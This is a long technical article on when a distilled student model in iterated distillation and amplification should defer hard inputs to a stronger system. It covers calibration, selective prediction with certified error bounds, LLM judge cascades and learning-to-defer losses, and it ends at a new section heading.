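# When a distilled model should hand hard or high-stakes inputs back to a stronger system

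## Why a distilled student might need to hand inputs back

Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) is a method for training a machine learning model on tasks that people can break into parts but cannot solve outright, or cannot solve often enough to supply training examples. The researcher Paul Christiano proposed it as a way to build AI systems that outperform their human trainers and still act in their interests. The method alternates two steps. In amplification, a slow system, called the amplified system, answers a question by splitting it into parts, giving them to many copies of the current model and combining their answers. In distillation, a fast model, the student, learns to give the same answers in a single call, with the amplified system as its teacher. The student then becomes the component of the next, stronger amplified system.

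The student imitates the amplified system imperfectly. Its designers can train it more, or they can let it pass some inputs back to the amplified system, which is called deferral or escalation. Deferral only helps if some signal available when the student answers distinguishes the inputs it fails on from the rest.

### The training loop

Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019) describe a simple form of the loop in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*. They sort tasks into classes T0, T1, T2 and so on, each harder than the last. People answer T0 tasks and demonstrate how to break a task from any higher class into finitely many tasks from the class below and combine the results. A model M learns to do both. The T0 answers are like the base case of a recursive algorithm, and the decompositions are like its recursive step. In the amplification step, M solves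 a T1 task by breaking it into T0 tasks, answering each in one call and combining the answers. In the distillation step, M trains on the solved T1 tasks and learns to answer T1 tasks in one call, without decomposing them. Repeating the two steps extends M to T2 and then to each harder class. If training worked perfectly in every round, a single call to M would eventually solve any task in the series, but even this result depends on the strong assumption that people can decompose every task into easier ones.

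AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, is a precedent for this loop. Its neural network suggests moves, a tree search runs the network many times to find better ones, and the network is then trained to predict the search's results. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a summary of Christiano's scheme, describes the search as an amplification of the network and the network as a distillation of the search. Go's rules determine who won, but IDA has no such external check, and its standard for a good answer comes only from how people decompose questions and combine the parts.

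In 2019, Evans and colleagues knew of only one implementation, *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* by Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018). It trained students on five algorithmic problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links, with a hand-written program decomposing the problems in place of a human. The students learned almost as quickly as comparison models trained on correct answers. They used about twice the computation per question, but needed only tens of thousands of example decompositions, while the comparison models needed tens of millions of solved problems. As Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, the experiments did not test whether people can decompose messy real tasks. *J-Zero* (2026), a self-training method, still uses decomposition, with prompts that tell a model to break a task into three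 to five simpler subtasks and then merge the solved subtasks into one answer.

### What a single call can miss

Evans and colleagues use multiplication to show where distillation can break down. Suppose a model M can already add. The easiest problems are single-digit products and multiplication by ten, and demonstrations show M how to split larger products. For example, 384 × 19 becomes 300 × 19 and 84 × 19. Then 300 × 19 becomes 300 × 10 and 300 × 9, while 84 × 19 becomes 80 × 19 and 4 × 19, and the splitting continues until only easy products remain. After enough rounds of iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), the student should return 7,296 in one call, without splitting the problem.

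A distilled student may never learn to do in one call what the full tree of calls does. A small, basic neural network cannot learn to multiply large integers in one call even when trained on correct answers, and IDA makes the learning harder because the student trains on answers that the model itself produced. A better network would remove that obstacle, but the number of calls in a tree of decompositions can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, and there is no general way to compress an exponential tree into one call. Evans and colleagues never implemented the multiplication example. They also note that the network inside AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, does not reproduce perfect play but still plays impressively by human standards, and formidably once the search is added back. A distilled model can be well worth having despite its errors, provided somebody knows where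 they are.

Six years later, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment close to the multiplication example. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, they trained a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) on pairs of four-digit numbers and their products, with no intermediate steps. A distillation step supplies data in this same form. The network got fewer than 1% of products right, and a version with six times as many layers did no better. The smaller network quickly learned the first digit of the product and the last two, and later learned the third from the end. It never learned the middle four, which depend on many digit products and carries.

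The same small architecture reached 100% when the researchers began with written intermediate steps and deleted some of them in each pass over the data, until only the question and the answer remained. The network therefore had the capacity for the computation, but ordinary training on questions and answers failed to find it. This makes multiplication weaker evidence of what a model can never do in a single call. It hardly matters for deferral, because a student that hasn't learned a task will get it wrong whether or not it could have learned it.

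Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues found in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that GPT-5.5, when it must answer without writing out any reasoning, correctly answers half of the questions that take people about three minutes. For questions this hard, a designer cannot tell from difficulty alone whether a particular answer is right.

### The fast process and the slow one

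Evans and colleagues expected distillation to fall short, and their third proposed project includes a remedy called "IDA, Fast and Slow". The fast process makes one call to a neural network. The slow process uses decomposition to make up to a fixed number n of calls to the same network. For every input, the algorithm runs the fast process first and then decides whether to run the slow one too. The problem includes a penalty for time and computation, so the decision has to weigh the slow process's greater accuracy against that penalty.

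They suggest two ways to make the decision. One is to train the decision rule end to end, running both processes on every training input so that the rule can adjust to what the slow process would have added. The other is to use a calibrated model, whose stated confidence matches how often it is right, as the fast process, and to call the slow process when that confidence is too low. The same decision could also be made during training, so that the slow process is used only on problems the student has not yet mastered.

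This was a project proposal, and it reports no results. Evans and colleagues say they were not working on the projects as of June 2019. They also acknowledge that a clever decision rule may be unnecessary. AlphaZero spent a fixed proportion of its remaining match time on each move, regardless of the position on the board. They therefore ask anyone who builds such a system to compare it with one that spends the same computation on every input, and with simple heuristics that spend more on larger problems.

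### What deferral changes in the argument

Without deferral, the case for IDA depends on the student matching its teacher on every input that matters. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* lists this as one of the conditions that seem necessary, saying that training must produce a much faster agent that behaves as its overseer would have and keeps everything important about the overseer's values. With deferral, the student can differ from its teacher on an input as long as something detects the difference.

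Without deferral, a distilled student must answer every input at least as well as its teacher, which nobody expects. If it can hand inputs back to the teacher, it can be worse on a considerable number of them, provided it hands all of those back. A student that hands everything back meets this condition but is useless, so the number of inputs it hands back must also be small. Deferral doesn't help with inputs that the teacher gets wrong.

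Deferral therefore depends on failures being easier to detect than to avoid, which is sometimes plainly the case. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator*, Zhang and Parkes (2023) built a fast-and-slow loop for addition, in which a model solved long sums by writing out steps and then trained to give the same answers directly. Without writing steps, the final model was right on 98 to 100% of sums with up to 29 digits. It was right on 88% at 30 digits, 52% at 32, 2% at 34, and none from 35 on. They did not add a deferral rule, but one that counted digits would have caught nearly all of these failures, and counting digits is far easier than adding.

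Few tasks have as clear a boundary between easy and hard inputs as a digit count provides. Questions in ordinary language have no such measure, and one legal or medical question can be harder than another without looking harder. In the extreme case, the only way to find out that an answer is wrong is to work out the right one. The check then takes as much work as the slow process, so deferral saves nothing.

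### How errors travel into later rounds

In IDA, a student's mistakes spread to later rounds because the next teacher builds its answers from the student's. Suppose a student is wrong on 1% of subquestions, the amplified system needs ten subanswers for each answer, errors are independent, and any wrong subanswer makes the final answer wrong. The amplified system is then wrong 9.6% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰). If the next student copies its teacher exactly, and ten of its answers go into each answer in the following round, the error rate rises to 63%. Now suppose that deferral catches nine in ten of the first student's errors and that the slow system answers those inputs correctly. The first student's error rate falls to 0.1%, and the error rates in the next two rounds fall to 1.0% and 9.5%.

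Deferral has to catch a wrong answer before the next student learns it from the training data. After that, the student gives the same wrong answer as its teacher, so handing the input back to that teacher doesn't correct the error.

The arithmetic is crude, but experiments have shown the same effect. Zhang and Parkes call it error avalanching. Small inaccuracies enter the training data, the next model learns them, and performance collapses within a few rounds. They delayed it with consistency checks. The model shortened each sum step by step, guessed the full answer after each of five steps, and took a majority vote. It also solved both a + b and b + a, and the procedure discarded the sum if the two results differed. With these checks, a model that had seen correct answers only for sums of up to six digits taught itself to add numbers of up to 29 digits. Training then stopped because errors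 had accumulated.

Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, saw wrong labels spread in the same way in multiplication, although their models write out intermediate steps and so are not single-call students. A model that started with correct examples of up to five by five digits, then trained on its own unfiltered answers, reached only 13.7% accuracy on six-by-six products after seven rounds. The researchers then trained five models in parallel, kept an answer only if at least four of them agreed on it, and threw out suspiciously short answers. By round 31, accuracy was nearly perfect on products of up to nine by nine digits. In their addition experiments, further training did not correct the old mistakes, and accuracy on wrongly labelled examples fell over later rounds.

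Lee and colleagues also found that their models could tolerate a fair amount of bad data before collapsing, and more in later rounds. A loop can therefore survive some undetected errors, so the calculation above, which assumes that every error spoils everything it touches, is too pessimistic. Both experiments still support catching errors early. They did so by discarding doubtful answers, which leaves a gap in the training data where the model is weak. Deferral would fill that gap with an answer from a stronger system.

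### Coverage, calibration and discrimination

Coverage is the fraction of inputs that the student answers itself, and the deferral rate is the fraction it hands back to the stronger system. A higher deferral rate is more cautious but uses the stronger system more. The rate doesn't show whether the student handed back the right inputs. Checking that requires looking at the student's confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that accompanies each answer.

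A student is calibrated if, among all answers that carry confidence p, a fraction p is right, whatever the value of p. Of the answers it gives with confidence 0.8, four in five should be correct. The usual measure of departure from this is the expected calibration error (ECE). Sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

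ECE = Σ [n(b) / N] × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

The sum runs over the bins b, and N is the total number of answers. For each bin, n(b) is the number of answers, conf(b) is their average confidence, and acc(b) is the fraction that are right. Here is an invented student with 1,000 answers in four bins.

| Answers in bin | Average confidence | Fraction right | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
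| 100 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 200 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 300 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 400 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.020 |

The ECE is 0.065. Suppose this student hands over the inputs in the two lower confidence bins. Its deferral rate is 30% and its coverage is 70%. Of the 225 inputs it would get wrong, 110 go back to the amplified system. The student answers the other 115 incorrectly, 40 of them with a confidence of about 0.95.

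The number of errors that get through at a given deferral rate depends on discrimination, the degree to which right answers receive higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means that every right answer ranks above every wrong one, and random scores would give 0.5. The student in the table has an AUROC of about 0.68 if all the answers in a bin share one confidence.

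A student's confidence can be well calibrated without separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a student faces 1,000 multiplications, 800 short and 200 long. It gets every short one right and every long one wrong, and reports a confidence of 0.8 on all of them. Exactly 80% of its answers are right, so its ECE is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every right answer ties with every wrong one. Confidence gives no reason to hand over one input before another, and a system that sends back 200 inputs at random will catch about 40 of the 200 errors. Conversely, a student that reports 0.99 whenever it is right and 0.98 whenever it is wrong is badly overconfident, yet a threshold between those two values would catch every error, provided there were enough checked answers to work out where to set it.

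The suggestion that a calibrated fast model should decide when to call the slow one is therefore incomplete. With a calibrated model, a designer knows how often answers given with 0.8 confidence are right, and can judge whether the slow process is worth running at that level. Discrimination determines whether the inputs handed back include the errors. Calibration is easier to repair. Evans and colleagues point to work by Guo and colleagues, who found that image-recognition networks are poorly calibrated by default and that rescaling their outputs with a single learned number largely corrects this. But a correction that preserves the order of the confidence scores does not change AUROC. Such a correction would not help the student that reports 0.8 for every input. It needs a signal that its confidence does not contain, such as the length of the numbers in that example.

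## Selective prediction: answering only above a confidence threshold

In selective prediction, a student returns its answer when its confidence is above a threshold and declines otherwise. A person, a larger model or the amplified system can then handle the declined input. Whoever sets the threshold can start from either a penalty for declining or a limit on errors.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow derived the best rule for a fixed price in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), after earlier work on character recognition. Let a wrong answer cost 1, a right answer cost nothing and declining cost c. For an input x, let r(x) be the probability that the student's answer is wrong. Answering then has an expected cost of r(x), while declining costs c whatever the input. The student should therefore answer only when

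r(x) < c

The total cost is a sum over inputs, so taking the cheaper option on each input minimises the total. If a wrong answer costs L instead of 1, the condition becomes r(x) < c/L. When a call to the amplified system costs 2 cents and a wrong answer costs a dollar, the student should answer only if its chance of error is below 2%. This rule ignores the amplified system's errors, which learning to defer takes into account.

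For a yes-or-no question, let p be the probability that the right answer is yes. If the penalty for declining is 0.2 times the penalty for a wrong answer, the student says yes when p is above 0.8, says no when p is below 0.2, and declines in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that it makes no difference whether p is 0.88 or 0.96, so the student only needs to know which side of each threshold p is on. If the relative penalty for declining were above 0.5, the student would never decline, because the more likely of two answers is wrong at most half the time. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, therefore use a confidence threshold of at least one half, which depends on the relative penalties for errors and rejections.

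Chow's rule uses the true probability of error, but a distilled model has only an estimate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule is no longer optimal when the estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. The penalty for abstaining can also be hard to quantify. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an autopilot that disengages.

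A designer who cannot say how bad a handoff is compared with an error can fix the highest acceptable error rate and answer as many inputs as possible within it, or fix the coverage and minimize the error rate. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, prove that both problems have the same kind of solution as Chow's, differing only in where the cutoff falls. The student answers inputs whose probability of error is below the cutoff and chooses at random if several inputs tie at it. A score that ranks inputs correctly by probability of error is therefore enough, even if its values are not probabilities.

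### The risk-coverage curve

Selective risk is the error rate among the inputs that the student answers. A risk-coverage curve plots this rate against coverage as the threshold moves. Here is the curve for an invented student with ten inputs, sorted by the student's confidence, highest first. Each row gives the result if the student answers that input and all those above it.

| Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Errors so far | Selective risk |
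|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 10% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.97 | right | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.95 | right | 30% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.92 | wrong | 40% | 1 | 25% |
| 0.88 | right | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 0.81 | right | 60% | 1 | 17% |
| 0.74 | right | 70% | 1 | 14% |
| 0.66 | wrong | 80% | 2 | 25% |
| 0.58 | right | 90% | 2 | 22% |
| 0.51 | wrong | 100% | 3 | 30% |

At a threshold of 0.70, the student hands back three inputs, two of which it would have got wrong, and the error rate on the rest falls by more than half. Raising the threshold to 0.90 increases the error rate, because the student hands back three more inputs it would have got right but still answers the one it gets wrong with 0.92 confidence. A perfect confidence score would have ranked the three mistakes lowest, giving no errors at 70% coverage.

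If each declined input carries a penalty of 0.2 and each error a penalty of 1, Chow's rule sets the confidence threshold at 0.8. The student then makes one error and declines four inputs, for a total penalty of 1.8, compared with 3 if it answered everything. In hindsight, a threshold of 0.94 would have reduced the total to 1.4, because it happens to exclude the one confident mistake.

The error rate at a given coverage depends on the confidence score as well as on the model. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two scores for the same network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with the network answering 60% of the images. The error rate was about 10% when the score was the network's highest class probability, and more than 20% when the score was based on how much the output varied as parts of the network were switched off at random.

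### A threshold with a stated guarantee

The three most confident answers in the table are all correct, but that is weak evidence that the student can be trusted above 0.94. A student that was wrong 63% of the time at that level would still get all three right about one time in twenty. To promise an error rate on new inputs, a designer needs more labelled examples that were not used in training, and a margin for sampling error.

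Suppose that n held-out inputs score above some threshold and the student gets k of them wrong. The upper bound on its true error rate is the value b that solves

Σ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, summed over j from 0 to k

The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer errors if the true error rate is b. If the true rate were higher than b, the probability of seeing so few errors would be below δ. With δ at 0.05, five errors in 100 answers give a bound of 10.2%, about twice the observed rate. Certifying an error rate of at most 10% takes at least 29 answers, even if all of them are correct, and certifying 1% takes at least 299.

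These figures hold for one threshold fixed in advance. A designer who tries many thresholds and keeps the best is more likely to pick one that does well on the held-out examples by chance. Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore divide δ among the thresholds they try. Their algorithm sorts the held-out examples by confidence and runs a binary search, lowering the threshold when the bound is below the target and raising it when the bound is above. With 5,000 examples, the search tries 13 thresholds and uses δ/13 for each. This guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the held-out examples, the selective risk is no higher than the bound.

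They set δ at 0.001 and tested the method on image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small pictures, their network was right 93.5% of the time when it answered every image. With a target error rate of 1%, it answered 79% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a 2% target, coverage was only 21% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and 59% on ImageNet, where an answer counted as right if the true label was among the network's five best guesses. The guarantee holds for any confidence score, but a poor score lowers coverage.

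*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes another way to account for the choice of threshold: pick the threshold on one set of examples and certify it on another, which avoids dividing δ. Without any such correction, the guarantee on the error rate can fail. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a counterexample in which a recently published rule, which scans all thresholds on a single set of data, exceeds its target error rate.

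### Language-model judges that escalate

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) applies the same bound to language models that judge which of two texts people would prefer. An answer counts as right if it matches the majority of human annotators. The method starts with a confidence threshold of 0.999 and lowers it in small steps until the bound exceeds the target, then keeps the last threshold that passed. Because the order is fixed and the procedure stops at the first failure, each step can use all of δ.

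The cascade uses Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo as judges, in order from cheapest to most expensive. Each judge gets a third of δ, and its threshold is set using only the held-out examples that the earlier judges declined. This matters because a stronger model in a cascade receives a harder mix of inputs than the cascade as a whole. The overall error rate is a weighted average of the judges' error rates, so it meets the target if each of them does.

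With 500 held-out examples and δ at 0.1, Jung and colleagues ran 1,000 random splits of the data. On summaries of online posts, with a target of 90% agreement, the cascade judged 55.7% of the pairs and met the target in 90.8% of the splits. GPT-4 alone, with a threshold of 0.9 that assumed its confidence was calibrated, judged 89.6% of the pairs but met the target in only 42% of the splits. Choosing GPT-4's threshold from the observed error rate, without the bound, gave 57.7% coverage and met the target in 47.5% of the splits. Using the bound therefore lowered coverage by two percentage points and roughly doubled how often the target was met.

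The last judge can also decline, so 44% of the summary pairs received no verdict. In IDA, the amplified system would normally have to answer whatever reaches it, so the guarantee would cover only the student's own answers.

The savings from a cascade depend on the baseline. To get a confidence score, Jung and colleagues had each judge imitate up to five annotators and averaged the results. On chatbot conversations, with a target of 85%, the cascade with five imitated annotators cost about 40% less than GPT-4 with five, but 2.8 times as much as a single GPT-4 call. Reducing the number of imitated annotators to one made the cascade a third cheaper than a single GPT-4 call and lowered coverage only from 63.2% to 60.9%.

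*SafeGround* (2026) applies the method to models that locate buttons and other targets on a screen. It accepts the primary model's prediction when its uncertainty is low enough and escalates otherwise.

### A cascade that scores students' explanations

Many designers choose a threshold by trying all of them and comparing the results. Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, did this for Khan Academy, an online education provider, using 1,200 conversations in which high-school students explained their mathematical reasoning to a chatbot. Each conversation had one or two criteria to score, which made 2,100 yes-or-no decisions on whether a student had met a criterion. Three experts made each decision, and the majority view counted as correct.

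Burleigh tested a small and a large model from each of three companies. The small model gave a brief reason, a verdict and then the probability, from 0 to 100, that its verdict was correct. Both models scored all 2,100 decisions, so Burleigh could work out afterwards what a cascade would have done at any threshold. Burleigh tried thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99, using the large model's verdict wherever the small model's confidence fell below the threshold.

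Burleigh measured success by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the experts and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Plain accuracy would have been misleading because a model that always answered "not met" would be right about 75% of the time. Burleigh discarded every threshold that was both more expensive and less accurate than another, then chose the cheapest remaining one whose kappa was within 0.02 of the large model's.

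| | Claude (Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6) | GPT (5.4-nano, 5.4) | Gemini (3.1 Flash-Lite, 3.1 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of small model's confidence | 0.857 | 0.757 | 0.678 |
| Threshold | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Deferral rate | 7% | 47% | 13% |
| Kappa, small model alone | 0.783 | 0.677 | 0.740 |
| Kappa, cascade | 0.802 | 0.763 | 0.783 |
| Kappa, large model alone | 0.819 | 0.770 | 0.810 |
| Cost saved against large model | 76% | 49% | 81% |
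| Median response time saved | 61% | 64% | 82% |

Claude Haiku's confidence best separated right verdicts from wrong ones, and handing 7% of its decisions to the large model closed about half of the gap between the two. GPT-5.4-nano's stated confidence tended to be too low, so the cascade had to hand over nearly half of the decisions to come within 0.02 of the large model.

No threshold met the criterion for Gemini, so Burleigh used the one with the highest kappa instead. Gemini's small model gave only three confidence values, all close to certainty. The 13% of decisions it flagged were hard, and its kappa on them was only 0.25. But every other decision had a confidence of at least 0.99, and the sweep could not separate the remaining errors from the correct verdicts.

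The 0.02 criterion is loose for Claude, because its small and large models differed by only 0.036. The uncertainty range for the cascade runs from a gain of 0.005 to a loss of 0.039 relative to the large model, so the data don't rule out that the cascade did no better than the small model alone. Choosing a good small model also mattered as much as deferral. Claude Haiku alone had a slightly higher kappa than the GPT cascade, at less than half the cost.

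Burleigh chose the thresholds on the same data used to measure their success and gave no bound for them. Choosing them on four fifths of the data and testing on the rest changed kappa by less than 0.005, so overfitting was slight here. The study covers seven criteria, four mathematics problems and one way of asking for confidence. Burleigh did not distil any of the small models from the larger model it was paired with.

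### What the guarantee leaves out

A certified error rate is an average over inputs like the held-out ones. A 5% error rate on answered inputs can mean 1% on nine tenths of them and 41% on the remaining tenth. If inputs like those in the remaining tenth become more common after deployment, the average error rate rises.

Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested a single threshold on 1,172 school science questions. The threshold was meant to keep errors within 10% in at least 95% of trials. When they changed the mix of easy and hard questions between calibration and test, errors exceeded that limit in up to 47% of trials. Errors still exceeded it in 9 to 11% of trials with the mix unchanged, which they attribute to the small calibration set of about 586 questions. Their procedure also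 tried 100 thresholds and chose the loosest that passed, without correcting for the number tried, which may have contributed.

Separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions eliminated violations in 500 trials for two of the three models. Coverage fell from 85% to 48% for one and from 70% to 48% for the other. Their error rates were about 2%, far below the permitted 10%, so much of the lost coverage was unnecessary. This remedy also requires defining the groups in advance and collecting enough labelled examples of each. Salem and colleagues exclude any group with fewer than 30 examples, which is roughly the minimum needed to certify an error rate of at most 10% when the model makes no errors.

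Declining to answer can even make a group worse off. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on five datasets in which a cue usually matches the right label but sometimes misleads. In celebrity photographs, for example, gender is correlated with hair colour. As the classifier declined more photographs, its average accuracy rose, but its accuracy fell in the group where it was already lowest. Where the cue misleads, a classifier that relies on it makes errors with high confidence and tends to give correct answers with low confidence, so raising the threshold removes these correct answers first.

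When classifiers judged whether one sentence follows from another, halving the coverage raised accuracy in every group, but unequally. Accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst. Jones and colleagues found that the problem largely went away when they first trained the classifiers to be about equally accurate in all groups, before letting them decline any inputs. This again requires knowing the groups. Neither a certified average nor a per-group average accounts for some errors doing more harm than others.

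The guarantee also lapses when the student changes. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* applies its certificate to the "complete frozen pipeline", from generating an answer to accepting it. Retraining tends to shift a classifier's scores, according to *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (2026), so a threshold of 0.9 may let through quite different inputs afterwards. Its remedy is to refit the conversion from raw to calibrated scores at every release. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends recalibrating whenever the domain, scoring rubric, response format or model generation changes, and checking the threshold even after rewording a prompt.

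*Lottery Tickets Are Not Deployment Tickets* (2026), which studies replacing a network with a sparser version, keeps the old threshold and counts the inputs on which the decision to accept or defer flips. This check needs no labels, but it cannot show whether the error rate rose or fell. Such changes can be improvements. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Deferral to Learning*, give a weak model advice from a stronger one without changing the weak model's threshold. They prove that the bound on its errors improves if more inputs pass the threshold and fewer of the answers are wrong, but checking whether both happen requires fresh labelled data.

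IDA retrains the student in every round, so each round needs a new threshold and a new set of held-out examples. With 500 examples, as in Jung and colleagues' experiments, that means 500 runs of the amplified system per round, which is a modest amount of compute compared with producing the training data. The labels are a harder problem, because on tasks that people cannot answer directly, they have to come from the amplified system. The certificate then limits how often the student disagrees with the amplified system, but not how often both make the same error.

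## Learning to defer: comparing the student with the system that would take over

A handoff helps only where the stronger system is more likely to be right than the student and the difference is worth the price of the call. A confidence threshold doesn't account for how much each handoff helps. In an invented example with two inputs, A and B, a wrong answer adds 1 to the loss and a call to the stronger system adds 0.05.

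| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the student is right | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Chance that the stronger system is right | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| Expected cost if the student answers | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Expected cost if the student defers | 0.49 | 0.10 |

A threshold on the student's confidence hands over A before B, because the student is less sure of A. A threshold of 0.60 hands over only A, for a total expected loss of 0.79, which is worse than the 0.75 from never deferring. A threshold of 0.80 hands over both, for a loss of 0.59. Handing over only B gives the lowest loss, 0.55, but no threshold on the student's confidence can produce that choice. The aim of learning to defer is to train a rule that can.

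### The deferral loss and its best rule

Let s(x) be the probability that the student is right on input x, t(x) the probability that the stronger system is right, and c the cost of the call. The deferral loss on a single input is

- 1 if the student answers and is wrong, and 0 if it answers and is right
- c if the student defers and the stronger system is right, and 1 + c if the stronger system is wrong

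Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, studied this loss for models that can hand a case to a human, such as a radiologist or a content moderator. On average, answering costs 1 − s(x) and deferring costs 1 − t(x) + c. The best rule is therefore to defer when

t(x) − s(x) > c

Chow's rule is the special case of this inequality in which the stronger system is always right. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) prove in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* that, for a given pair of models, no rule has a lower expected loss than the inequality. They also show that a cap on the deferral rate leads to the same kind of rule, with the cap determining c. A wrong decision raises the expected loss by the difference between the two sides of the inequality: 0.04 for handing over A and 0.20 for keeping B. Mistakes near the boundary,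 where the two sides are almost equal, therefore add little loss.

*Signed Rescue Routing* (2026), a paper on cascades of language models, sorts inputs by whether each model is right. Escalating helps when only the large model is right, does harm when only the small one is, and changes nothing when both are right or both are wrong. The difference t(x) − s(x) is therefore the probability that escalating helps minus the probability that it does harm. A value near zero can mean that the models nearly always succeed and fail together, or that help and harm are both common and cancel out.

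Mozannar and Sontag's main analysis sets c, the penalty for deferring, to zero, which is reasonable when a model and a human have different strengths. In IDA, however, if the amplified system is at least as accurate as its student on every input, setting c to zero would send it every input. The student would handle inputs itself only if deferring carried a penalty.

The loss compares both systems' answers with the truth, which is a problem in IDA wherever the labels come from the amplified system. That system always matches its own labels, so t(x) is 1 everywhere and the best rule is again Chow's. A rule trained on these labels will send hard inputs to the amplified system even where that system also fails. Learning where the amplified system fails requires answers from another source, such as problems with checkable solutions or a much longer run of that system.

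### Training with "defer" as an extra answer

Neural networks learn through small changes to their weights that reduce a loss. The deferral loss counts errors, so a small change usually has no effect on it and occasionally makes it jump, which gives no indication of how to adjust the weights. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) note that this makes the loss intractable to minimise directly for most families of models. Training therefore uses a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss.

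Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats "defer" as one more answer. A classifier with K possible answers gets K + 1 outputs, which a softmax converts into positive shares that add up to 1. The student defers when the "defer" share is at least as large as every other. For an example with right answer y, the surrogate is

−log share(y) − [stronger system right] × log share(defer)

where the bracket is 1 if the stronger system answered correctly and 0 otherwise. Every example rewards the right answer, and examples on which the stronger system succeeds also reward deferring.

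Suppose a question has three possible answers with true probabilities 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15, and the stronger system is right with probability 0.80. The shares that minimise the expected surrogate are proportional to these four numbers. Dividing by their sum, 1.80, gives 0.31, 0.17 and 0.08 for the answers and 0.44 for "defer". The student defers because 0.80 is more than 0.55, which is the right choice when calls are free. Dividing by the sum never changes which number is largest, so the surrogate reproduces the best rule on every input. A more general version of the surrogate accounts for the cost of a call by reducing the reward for deferring.

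A surrogate loss is called consistent, or Bayes-consistent, if bringing it down to its lowest possible value also brings the deferral loss down to its lowest possible value. Consistency is a minimum requirement, and it assumes a model that could represent any function. A distilled student is small by design, and the lowest surrogate loss it can reach may come with a poor deferral rule.

Researchers have therefore looked for stronger guarantees. One, called realizable consistency, requires that if some model in the chosen family would make no deferral errors, minimising the surrogate loss within that family finds such a model. Mao, Mohri and Zhong report that later work by Mozannar and others showed that the 2020 surrogate lacks this property. Another guarantee bounds how far the deferral loss can be from its minimum when the surrogate loss is close to its own minimum but not at it, as is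 usual after training.

### Training the student and the rule together

Mozannar and Sontag train the classifier and the deferral rule jointly, so that the classifier can adapt to the expert that handles deferred inputs. Their argument uses data with two groups and a classifier that can only draw a straight line. No single line separates the classes well in both groups, but one line does in the smaller group, and the expert is perfect on the larger. Training the classifier alone produces a compromise that fits neither group, while joint training can fit it to the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert.

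In 200 simulations of this kind, the jointly trained system was on average 6.4 percentage points more accurate than one that trained a classifier and a model of the expert separately and then compared their confidence. The jointly trained system had this advantage only with a setting that stopped the classifier from fitting examples the expert already got right.

The gains on real images were smaller unless training data were scarce. On CIFAR-10, with simulated experts that were perfect on some classes and guessed on the rest, joint training was ahead by about one percentage point on average. With only 2,000 training images and an expert that knew five of the ten classes, joint training reached 70.1% accuracy against 62.3% for the separate method, partly because it trains one network instead of two. With an expert simulated from human annotators' labels, joint training raised accuracy from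 95.1% to 96.3%, but the classifier answered only 52% of the images itself, compared with 79% for the separate method. These experiments put no penalty on calls to the expert. With even a modest penalty, the extra deferrals could have cancelled the gain.

*When in Doubt, Summon the Titans* (2021) applies a similar idea to distillation. It divides the training examples into easy and hard ones, penalises the student more for errors on the easy ones, and has the student route hard inputs to its large teacher. A small network can then use its limited capacity on inputs it has a chance of getting right.

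This suits a student whose only job is to answer users. In IDA, the next amplified system also relies on the student, so every kind of subquestion the student was allowed to neglect in training will need a slow call in the next round. A student that always leaves a class of inputs to its teacher also never takes over that class.

### Adding a rule to a finished student

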